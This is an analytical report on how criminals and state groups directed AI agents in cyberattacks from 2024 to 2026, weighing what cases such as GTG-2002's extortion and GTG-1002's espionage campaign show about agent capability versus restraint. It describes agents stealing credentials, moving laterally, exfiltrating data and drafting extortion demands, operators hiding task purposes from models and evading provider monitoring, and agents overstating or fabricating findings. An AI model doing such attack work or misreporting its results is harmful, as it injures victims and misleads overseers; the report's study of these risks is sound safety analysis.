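# What criminal and state misuse of AI agents shows about what agents can do

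## What directed misuse is and why it bears on restraint

Directed misuse of an AI agent means that a person gives the agent a harmful goal and the agent does some or all of the work. Since 2025, criminals and state espionage groups have used agents this way to break into computer networks, copy data and extort the owners. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act on computer systems as well as write text. The model chooses a step, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next step. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models misuse dangerous capabilities, distinguishes agents from language models that mainly answer prompts with text, because agents make decisions and act on them, typically with no user stepping in before the task ends.

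A model's scaffolding is the code, tools, memory files and instructions that let it work through long tasks. The same model can get much further with good scaffolding than with poor, and outsiders can build their own. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, warns that a developer's testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task. The developer therefore has to show that its testers come reasonably close to what an attacker could build.

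Agents also need credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system. An agent that answers billing questions for a company may hold a key to the customer database. It might use that key to copy every record, or try it on other systems. If the agent never does either, the company would want to know why, because the reason determines how long the good behaviour will last.

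### Three explanations of restraint

Restraint here means that an agent does not abuse access it has, whatever the reason. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a small example of abuse. A user asks a cooking assistant for recipes, and the assistant searches the recipe database, then queries the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. It has permission to read both. The framework assesses the overall course of the work separately from each action. The overall course passes because the assistant is still looking for recipes, but the medical query fails. The same query would pass in a healthcare task. Whether an agent has abused its access therefore depends on the purpose of the action as well as on permission.

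The billing agent may leave the database alone because it is unwilling, unable or unaware. "Unwilling" means that the model is disposed not to act this way, usually because of its training, and the word implies nothing about an inner life. An unable agent would fail if it tried, perhaps because it could not work out which systems the key opens or lost its place halfway through. An unaware agent has never noticed the opportunity, because nothing in a billing question leads it to check what else the key opens.

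All three explanations look the same in the company's logs, which show an agent answering billing questions. But they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do later. Inability ends when the company swaps in a stronger model, perhaps in a routine upgrade. Unawareness ends when a task, or a message planted by an attacker, makes the agent notice the chance. Only unwillingness could last through both changes, and how well it lasts would depend on how firmly training has fixed it.

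Writers on AI safety have drawn similar distinctions. Clymer and colleagues separate arguments from inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), from control (it could not do so given the safeguards around it) and from trustworthiness (it could, but reliably behaves as intended). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an independent assessment of agents in use inside four AI companies, uses the categories of means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place. Means and motive match "unable" and "unwilling" fairly well, but opportunity does not match "unaware", because an agent can have an opportunity without noticing it.

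Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, judged that safety arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to weaken, because models keep improving. They expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, but those are hard to establish. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent's tendencies depend partly on the conditions in which it works, so a test of those tendencies can become outdated when the conditions change. The less a company knows about those conditions, the more it has to rely on assessing what the agent can do.

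### What a person's intent adds

Philosophers distinguish ability from inclination in a way that fits these cases closely. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they take no position on whether models have intentions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes capability from propensity, which is a model's behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrain from doing so.

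Ordinary use seldom shows what an agent could do if it tried. The billing agent has no reason to attempt a theft, so its record contains no attempts, failed or successful. A criminal who directs an agent supplies the intent, often the target, and sometimes a stolen key. If the agent then gets through the victim's network, inability becomes a poor explanation for why a similar agent with similar access behaves well. That second agent may still be unwilling to attack or unaware that it could. The attack cannot show whether an agent left to itself would have noticed the opportunity, because the criminal pointed it out.

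*PropensityBench* designs its scenarios so that the result depends on the model's choice rather than its ability, and adds messages that pressure the agent to finish its task. In directed misuse, by contrast, a person chooses the goal, and the outcome shows how far the agent can get.

Harding and Sharadin give two cautions about laboratory tests that also apply to evidence from misuse. First, one success may be luck, so a single hand-picked example is weaker evidence than success across a range of cases. Published accounts of misuse are hand-picked almost by definition. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as its most notable and novel finds, and says that they are not typical. Harding and Sharadin allow, however, that for some harmful capabilities even one success may be worrying enough. Second, a change of prompt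 can make a failing model succeed, so an agent's failure at an attacker's task does not show that it lacks the ability.

Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to make malware with a model's help even if the model could not make it alone. When a skilled intruder picks the targets, repairs the agent's mistakes and decides when to move on, both contribute to the break-in, and the agent's contribution may be modest.

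Scaffolding also complicates the comparison. Harding and Sharadin normally treat it as part of the background, but they accept that very elaborate scaffolding amounts to a new model. A model inside a purpose-built attack framework, with scanners, a memory of past sessions and helper agents, may do things that the same model could not do with two tools in a billing department. Evidence from the attack framework applies to the billing department only to the extent that the model has similar tools and access in both.

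### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists often call the sequence of steps in an attack the "kill chain". The names vary, but most intrusions for money go through five steps.

The attacker first finds targets by scanning the internet for exposed systems or researching an organisation and its staff. The attacker then gets in by exploiting a software flaw, tricking an employee, or logging in with a stolen or exposed credential, which requires no software flaw. In one group of data thefts that Anthropic investigated, most intrusions began with compromised credentials.

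The first system an attacker reaches rarely holds anything valuable, so the third stage is gaining more access. Attackers search for more credentials, acquire an administrator's rights, and move to other systems in the same network, which specialists call lateral movement. They may also create new credentials so that they keep their access after the victim changes its passwords. Then they take the data (exfiltration). In the last stage, criminals profit by selling the data or the access, stealing money directly, or threatening to publish what they took, while spies usually stop after taking the data.

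Real operations double back. Stolen files often contain credentials for another system or another company, and the attacker starts again from there.

A company's own agent starts partway through this sequence because it is already inside, with a working credential, which an outside attacker spends the first two stages trying to get. What directed agents do after entry therefore bears more closely on restraint than how well they scan the internet or write deceptive emails. An agent that could never have broken in from outside might still do a lot of damage with a credential the company gave it.

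### Assisting and acting

A language model can assist an attacker by giving advice or writing text and code for a person to use, or it can act as an agent and take steps on the victim's systems itself. Only the second kind of misuse is direct evidence of what an agent can do with real access.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a clear case of assistance. Accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals asked ChatGPT for help with malware. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI stated that its models "were not used to execute" any of the attackers' tools. It also said it could not independently verify what happened outside its platform, so the code may have worked in a real attack, failed, or never been used. Such a case is good evidence that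 a model can write certain kinds of program, but almost none about how an agent would perform inside a victim's network.

Acting demands more because the agent must handle failed commands and unfamiliar system settings, and remember what it has already tried. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI risks, drew the same distinction, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The review accepted that AI could help at several steps of an attack, including finding weaknesses and writing malicious code. But it found that agents carrying out attacks ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and could not recover from simple errors without a person's help.

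Some work is hard to classify. An agent that spends days writing and testing malware on the attacker's own computers, with no one watching, shows impressive autonomy, but it is still assisting until it touches a victim's systems. Writing a ransom note is also assisting, even when the same agent stole the data. One operation can include both kinds of help, and investigators can usually sort them step by step if they recorded who did what.

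### From chatbots to agents, 2024 to 2026

The early reports describe little more than assistance. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published findings on five groups with links to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. The groups used chatbots to research satellites and think tanks, write basic scripts, translate technical papers and draft phishing emails, which trick their readers into giving up access. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) called this use "another productivity tool" and reported no significant attacks using the models the two companies monitored closely. Google published similar findings on its Gemini chatbot in January 2025. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused the chatbot but had not developed new techniques.

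The change came during 2025, but unevenly. In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) stated that models were performing sophisticated attacks themselves, "not just advising on how to carry them out", and in November the company described a highly automated campaign suspected to be state-sponsored. That same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive and were deploying malware that used AI to alter its behaviour while running. But OpenAI's October report still found attackers adding AI to their existing methods and gaining no new offensive abilities from it.

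In 2026 Anthropic found that the methods it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, helped by attack frameworks that anyone can download. In most of the operations it described that September, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In a public tally, *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 27 incidents listed for 2024, 13 of 80 for 2025, and 79 of 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The tally counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from closer attention.

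More reports followed that month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its title that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers had autonomous agents work on intrusions with standard tools. Switzerland confirmed the first five attacks there that used AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported that four had succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.

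By the end of 2026, there were enough cases to ask what the agents did themselves and what the people directing them did. It is harder to say whether the ability the agents showed is evidence about agents that nobody directs to attack.

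## Where the evidence comes from and what the counts show

Investigators learn what an agent did in an attack from three kinds of record: the AI provider's logs, files found on the attacker's machines, and traces in the victim's systems. Each covers a different part of the operation, and an investigator usually has only one. Public tallies count the published accounts of these attacks.

### The provider's telemetry

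Telemetry is the provider's record of prompts, model outputs and tool calls. It also includes the result of each command, because that result goes back to the model. If a command lists the tables in a victim's database, the provider's investigators can often read the list. Telemetry is also the best evidence of how the person and the agent divided the work, because it separates what the person asked for from what the agent chose to do.

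The evidence is weaker on outcomes. Anthropic states in its September 2026 report that thieves reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. It reports only that intruders in an energy company's systems "claimed" they could remotely control the current in customers' car chargers. Influence campaigns are easier to check than data thefts, because propaganda has to appear in public to work, while a stolen database may never surface. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* has a separate section on impact for each of the two campaigns it covers.

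Attackers also hide from providers. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Anthropic labels this hacktivist GTG-50029 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its term for groups it has seen misusing AI). The hacktivist also had agents check findings from several AI models, and each provider's telemetry covers only its own models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers leaves no telemetry with any provider.

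Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's telemetry, so they depend on the developer's summary. Anthropic does publish technical traces for several groups, such as the network addresses they attacked from, which other defenders can look for in their own records. Occasionally a second company has investigated the same methods. For example, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests, a technique Microsoft had already published its own account of in July 2026.

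### Logs from attackers' machines

An agent on a long task leaves a lot of writing behind. One Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that its agents could resume a campaign in a later session. Attackers sometimes leave such files on open servers, where security researchers find them. A criminal in the same Anthropic report also exposed the address of a staging server and several access tokens for Telegram bots.

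Recovered logs can contain the operator's own prompts and the agent's failed commands, and they can cover work done with models from different companies. A security firm can use them to reconstruct an operation without the AI developer's help. But the files may be incomplete, and an agent's note that it has broken into a system may be wrong. The sample is also skewed toward operators who protect their own servers badly, and they may be less skilled than others.

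### Traces in the victim's systems

A victim's investigators work from login records, network traffic and changed or copied files. They can best establish whether the attack succeeded and what the attackers took. But they normally have no access to the prompts, so they must infer that an agent was used from the speed of the intrusion or from leftover code.

Google's threat-intelligence team found that automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. These traces make agents easier to catch, but they also make victims more likely to notice clumsy agents than careful ones. Victims may mistake a slow, careful agent for a human intruder.

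A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how the records fit together. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that on 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent in its infrastructure. OpenAI later confirmed that its models were responsible. The security company 7AI reconstructed the path of the attack from disclosures by OpenAI, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. The victim could identify an intruding agent but needed the developer to confirm where it came from. Investigators of directed attacks face the same problem, although this case was not directed misuse because nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

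### Which cases become public

Every published case is one that somebody detected. Attackers who evaded both the provider and the victim are missing, and they may be the most capable, so the published cases could make agents look less capable than they are. Developers also choose cases that are notable or new, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own. This leaves out ordinary failures, which makes agents look more capable than they are.

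Publishers also have a commercial interest in what they report. A misuse report advertises the developer's vigilance, and Anthropic notes in its September report that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which carry stronger safeguards. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (2026), for example, is about one operator who had a system of 12 agents and targeted organisations in 11 countries. These figures measure the size of the effort, not how many targets the operator breached. A commercial motive affects which findings a company writes up and which number it puts in the headline, though it does not make the findings false.

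### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Studying a larger sample is one way to avoid relying on cases chosen because they are striking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic selected these 832 from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail to identify the users' techniques, so people who tried one thing and gave up are probably under-represented.

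Anthropic first summarized each account's activity. Guru and colleagues then extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting credentials. The accounts covered all 14 tactics and 482 distinct techniques, with 13,873 observations in total. That averages about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. An observation therefore seems to be one account's use of Claude for one technique, not one attack.

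| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of the observed activity was preparation. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of observations, or roughly 100, and exfiltration made up 2.8%. Yet 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So most of these people had an agent available, but few used it to move through a victim's network.

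The 54 accounts are the most relevant to what agents can do with access, but the count does not show how many involved an agent acting on its own. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that picks its next step and carries it out without a person, so an account whose user asked for advice on moving through a network could get the same label as one whose agent did it. The label also does not record whether the move worked.

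This gap in the catalogue is clearest in GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to the counts for dozens of accounts they rated medium risk, but gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. They attribute the difference to scaffolding that let the agent link the stages of an attack, although outside experts have disputed how much Anthropic's original report proved. The number of techniques is also a weak indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

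### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues score risk out of 100. They give up to 35 points for threat, which covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for what they call vulnerability, meaning how far the model could enable the requested harm and how easily the user could automate it through that interface. The other 30 points are for actual or potential impact. Claude grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and tool use.

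A traditional risk equation multiplies the three quantities:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

If any of them is zero, the result is zero, because an attack that lacks one ingredient will not succeed. Anthropic's score adds them:

score = threat + vulnerability + impact

Suppose someone with clear criminal intent uses Claude to build working malware, and no victim is ever identified. Multiplying the component scores would give a risk of zero, while adding them could give as much as 35 + 35 + 0 = 70, well above the sample's average of 46.8. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they want to catch such a person early. They accept that the resulting score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

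The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work with less effort. They say better detection may also have contributed, since investigators who notice more of a user's activity have more to score.

Other explanations are possible. Anthropic released stronger models during the year, and part of the score depends on what the model can enable, so the same request might have scored higher later. If many accounts were just below the cut-off for medium risk, a small general increase in scores would have pushed many of them over it.

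The techniques changed much less than the scores. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a compromised system or network) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and found that the most common techniques stayed much the same all year. This is decent evidence of a drift towards work inside victims' networks, but the jump from 33% to 56% probably exaggerates its size.

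### Public tallies

Anyone looking beyond one company's customers has to rely on public tallies, which differ greatly in what they count. Editors of the long-running AI Incident Database treat each news report as evidence and group reports of the same event under one incident number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks media coverage automatically, so its numbers depend on press attention. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gave the AI Incident Database's total as 1,140 incidents, at a time when the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month. Both trackers cover AI harms of every kind, and hacking is a small part of them.

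Automated classification adds its own errors. MIT offers a searchable version of the AI Incident Database and warns users that a language model assigned the categories. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written entry about a man who directed a Chinese AI model through the messaging app Telegram, shows the risk. According to the entry, the autonomous attacks failed because they could not get past authentication, and he then stole data by hand, using conventional methods. A researcher who counted from the title and the recorded harm would wrongly list a successful autonomous attack.

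*AI Hacking Incidents*, the tally that showed AI doing more of the attack work each year, is narrower and more careful about evidence. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, maintains it. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he said he had built the site over a few weeks from published reports, and that it certainly contained omissions and mistakes. A week later, Schneier (2026) pointed readers of his security blog to it in *Tracking Incidents of Hacking Using AI Tools*.

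On 17 November 2026 the tally listed 289 incidents since January 2023. Miessler graded 146 of them "confirmed", which requires a statement from the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as telemetry or recovered prompts. Another 110 were "strong", meaning a credible security firm or agency had inferred AI use, for instance from the style of the code. The remaining 33 were "suspected", often based on weak evidence or the attacker's own word.

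These grades cover only whether the attacker used AI, not whether the attack worked. For example, one confirmed entry from April 2024 is an attempt to deceive staff at LastPass, a password-manager company, with a cloned voice of its chief executive. Many of the early entries are similar frauds that used fake voices or video and involved no agent.

A separate grade covers autonomy. Miessler sorts incidents by how much of the attack the AI ran, going by the published reports:

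| Role of the AI | Incidents | Share of 289 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the attack on its own | 25 | 9% |
| Semi-autonomous | 67 | 23% |
| Assisted a person | 197 | 68% |

The top two rows together cover the 92 incidents in which AI did attack work itself. A grade can be no more reliable than the report it is based on. If a security firm calls an attack "autonomous" without explaining who chose the targets or fixed the errors, Miessler has little information to grade it by, and "semi-autonomous" can cover a wide range of arrangements.

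Few incidents have independent confirmation. Two or more independent publishers reported 57 of them, one publisher reported 201, and 31 came solely from other incident databases. A single publication can also add several incidents to the count. Microsoft and OpenAI described five state-linked groups in February 2024, and these appear as five entries, nearly a fifth of that year's total. A long report that a developer publishes in September can therefore produce a peak for that month, regardless of how many attacks took place then.

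### What the counts can support

The tally of 92 incidents is good evidence that agents have repeatedly done attack work on real systems. Some of the incidents may turn out to be exaggerated, but nearly all the reports would have to be wrong for this finding to be false. The reports come from AI developers, security firms, governments and journalists, who worked from different records and do not all share the same interests.

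None of the counts gives a success rate, because that would require a record of failed attempts. Miessler's companion index of open-source attack frameworks has the same limit. It lists 154 frameworks, of which 14 have appeared in real attacks and seven have links to confirmed breaches. Seven out of 14 is not a success rate, because the index counts tools rather than attempts, and one tool may have failed hundreds of times before a breach.

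Some reports give figures for both attempts and successes. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), an insurance-industry news report, describes attackers who used agents against more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies, in some cases for about $50. That suggests roughly one success in twelve, though one company can own many websites, and a campaign that breached nobody would probably not have made the news.

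The true frequency of agent attacks is also unknown. Some of the tally's growth since 2025 is surely real, because attack frameworks have spread widely, but nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from closer attention to such attacks.

The missing success rate matters more than the missing frequency for judging what agents can do. Repeated success against different victims is unlikely to be luck, but Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability also requires reliability, which is hard to judge without data on the failures. The detailed case reports are more useful for judging reliability than the totals, because some follow an operation step by step and include the steps a person had to repair.

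## How people and agents divided the work in the 2025 campaigns

Anthropic investigated two campaigns in 2025 closely enough to report what the operator and the agent each did at every stage. A criminal ran the first for money, and Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes it. The second was espionage, and *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes it. Both operators used Claude Code, and the agent worked inside victims' networks in both campaigns.

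### The extortion campaign, GTG-2002

The criminal, whom Anthropic labels GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, but did not encrypt the victims' files, which ransomware gangs usually do.

The operator wrote much of the direction in advance. Claude Code can read a file of standing instructions in every session, and the operator's file contained preferred methods, a seven-step checklist for any new network, rules for ranking targets and a false account of the work's purpose. Anthropic published reconstructed examples of the campaign's files and session notes, not the originals. According to one example, the operator had turned off confirmations, so the agent presumably did not stop for permission before each action.

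To find targets, the agent scanned thousands of VPN gateways, which staff use to connect to their employer's network remotely, and sorted the results by country and technology. The operator had no fixed list of victims and pursued whatever the scans found.

It is harder to tell who broke in. In one reconstructed example, the operator supplied access details, and Anthropic later wrote that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs, so in at least some cases the agent seems to have started with access. Once inside, it found the servers that control logins and hold databases, and extracted several sets of credentials. But Anthropic also describes the agent's role at this stage as giving real-time "guidance" on lateral movement, which could mean that the agent suggested steps and the operator carried them out.

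The agent also disguised the operator's software to evade antivirus programs, and offered new methods when the first attempts failed. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether the agent noticed those failures itself, as an agent working alone would have to, or the operator reported them.

The agent's role was clearest after the theft. It extracted social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents from the stolen files, and analysed victims' finances to decide how much to demand. It then wrote ransom notes that quoted exact financial figures and staff numbers and made threats based on the regulations in each victim's industry. For each victim, it drew up a "profit plan" comparing ways to make money, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data, or extorting individuals named in the data.

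The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually within 48 to 72 hours, although Anthropic says elsewhere in the same report that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not report how many victims paid, so readers cannot judge whether the agent set the ransoms well.

Anthropic says the agent made both tactical and strategic decisions about how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. The operator still chose extortion as the goal, dropped some targets, and gave the agent specific tasks, such as repairing a broken tool or finding a victim's financial systems.

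Anthropic's descriptions of the campaign vary. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat-intelligence team, told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted by OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November the company said that people "remained very much in the loop" in the same campaign. Both can be true if "end-to-end" means that the agent took part in every stage of the attack, with a person directing it throughout.

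### The espionage campaign, GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic’s AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* put the number at four. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that most of the attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

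People did a lot of work before the first attack. They built a framework that split each operation into small tasks, gave these to several agents, tracked progress and passed results from one stage to the next. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called building this framework "human intensive" and the hardest part of the whole system. The operators also hid the purpose of the tasks from the model, so its cooperation is poor evidence of what it would have done had it known, but the results are still evidence of what it could do.

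Once the framework was running, people and agents divided the work as follows, according to Anthropic:

| Stage | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Entered each target and started the framework | Almost nothing |
| Surveying the target | Reviewed the results before any break-in | Mapped systems and listed hundreds of services, on several targets at once |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the plan and approved it | Found a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and used it after approval |
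| Gaining more access | Reviewed stolen credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems | Collected credentials, worked out what each one opened, and moved between systems |
| Taking data | Approved what to copy out | Searched databases, created an account to get back in later, and sorted the data by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams | Documented the whole attack so that others could resume it |

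People spent much less time on the work than the agents did. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the agents worked for 1 to 4 hours and the person for 2 to 10 minutes. In its example of a database theft, the agents worked for 2 to 6 hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes.

The agents also did a lot before each approval. In the break-in example, they had tested their code against the target before the person approved the exploit. In the database example, they had extracted password data, created the new account and downloaded the results before anyone approved what to take. MITRE, which publishes the ATT&CK catalogue, classes part of this as collecting data in one place before exfiltration. A person could still have refused the final step, but by then the agents had made many choices inside the victim's network that nobody had reviewed individually.

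Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing (trying to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses), such as network scanners and password crackers. The framework connected them to the agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The agents chose among known methods, interpreted the results and adapted the next step accordingly.

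### False and overstated findings

The agents in GTG-1002 sometimes reported successes that had not happened. Anthropic found that the agents claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check the agents' claims before relying on them.

It is unclear how often this happened, because Anthropic has published no count and the accounts differ. The full report states that the model "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", the web post mentions only occasional hallucinations, and Graham told Congress that the models hallucinated frequently.

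An agent that tests its own claims could catch a false credential without help, because the login would fail. Mistaking public information for a secret is harder to catch, because the agent has to know what is already public and what a spy would find valuable.

The reviews probably did more than give permission. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks the model's output or sends the model back to work. But a person who spends ten minutes on four hours of an agent's work can check only a small part of it. Graham said operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with those times unless they did much of the checking outside the sessions in Anthropic's examples.

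### What the 80 to 90% figure counts

The best-known figure from GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has been inconsistent about what that work includes. The full report applies the figure to tactical work, which it contrasts with strategic supervision, and puts people's part at 10 to 20% of total effort. Anthropic's web post applies it to the whole campaign. Graham's written testimony applies it to tasks, and his spoken statement applies it to work that had previously required people.

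Anthropic based the estimate on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests to the model and patterns of activity. At the peak the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Anthropic originally gave the rate as thousands per second in its web post and corrected it the next day. It also noted that the model took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that the model was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

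This is good evidence that a person did not issue most of the requests, but request volume is a poor measure of useful work. An agent that fails at the same login 500 times generates more requests than one that succeeds on the first try. The agent's share of the work could also include time spent pursuing a false finding.

The agents' share of the work in a single break-in depends heavily on how it is measured. Anthropic's break-in example lists five tasks for the agents and two actions for the person, reviewing and approving, so the agents did five of seven items, or 71%. The five tasks contain 14 smaller steps. If those are counted instead, the agents did 14 of 16, or 88%. Measured by time, their share is between 86% and 99%.

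None of the counts appears to include the work of building the framework. Leaving it out may be reasonable when estimating how much labour each extra target requires, because the group could reuse the framework across about 30 targets, but it is a serious omission when judging what the agents could have done alone.

Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that the model did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Ten elevenths is 91%, so this may be much the same estimate in another form. Either way, it measures uplift, or how much more someone achieves with AI than without it. A manager who does one eleventh of a team's work may still make the decisions that the other ten people depend on.

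### Why the share does not measure independence

An agent can do nearly all the steps of an operation and still be unable to finish it alone, if it would fail at the few steps left to a person. According to an estimate in the web post, people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an operation has five such points and that an agent takes over all of them. At each one it chooses acceptably with probability p, and one bad choice ends the operation. Suppose also that the choices are independent, so that the result at one point does not change the odds at another. The chance that the agent completes the chain alone is then:

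p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

If p is 0.8, the chance is about 33%. If p is 0.95, it is about 77%. The result also changes with the number of decision points:

| Chance of an acceptable choice at each point | 4 points | 5 points | 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% | 74% |
| 98% | 92% | 90% | 89% |

If a person made the five decisions, all three agents could do the same 80 to 90% of the work, and their differences would appear only if they worked without that person.

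Real choices are probably not independent. An agent might make every choice well on simple networks and every choice badly on complicated ones. If 80% of networks were simple, it would still choose well 80% of the time at each point, but it would complete 80% of its operations instead of 33%. It may also be too pessimistic to assume that one bad choice ruins an operation, because an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and try again.

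An attacker with many targets may accept poor odds on each one, because an agent that can't be relied on to complete any particular operation might still breach one of them. VentureBeat's figure is four breaches. If the operators made every decision acceptably, replacing them with agents that made each decision acceptably with probability p = 0.8 would have reduced the expected number of breaches to about 1.3. With p = 0.95, the expected number would have been about 3.1.

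Anthropic has not published how often GTG-1002's operators rejected or changed what the agents proposed, so nobody outside the investigation can estimate p for GTG-1002. Removing the operators would have made little difference if they approved everything unchanged, but a large difference if they rejected half the proposals.

The agents' pauses for approval don't show that they were unable to continue, because the number of approval points is partly a choice about scaffolding. Graham testified that the models "still requested approval" before moving to the next stage, and he presented this as a limitation. But Klein described a framework in which the agent waited for a person's review before moving on to penetration testing. Spies have reason to want that control, since a careless intrusion could expose the whole operation. The number of approval points is also a poor guide to how much help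 an agent needed. GTG-2002's operator had turned confirmations off but, according to Anthropic, directed the work more closely than GTG-1002's operators did.

### Objections and later evidence

Outside researchers began criticising the November report the day after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that attackers leave behind. In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations. That may have helped those organisations, but it did not let the public check the report's account. Anthropic also did not name any of the victims.

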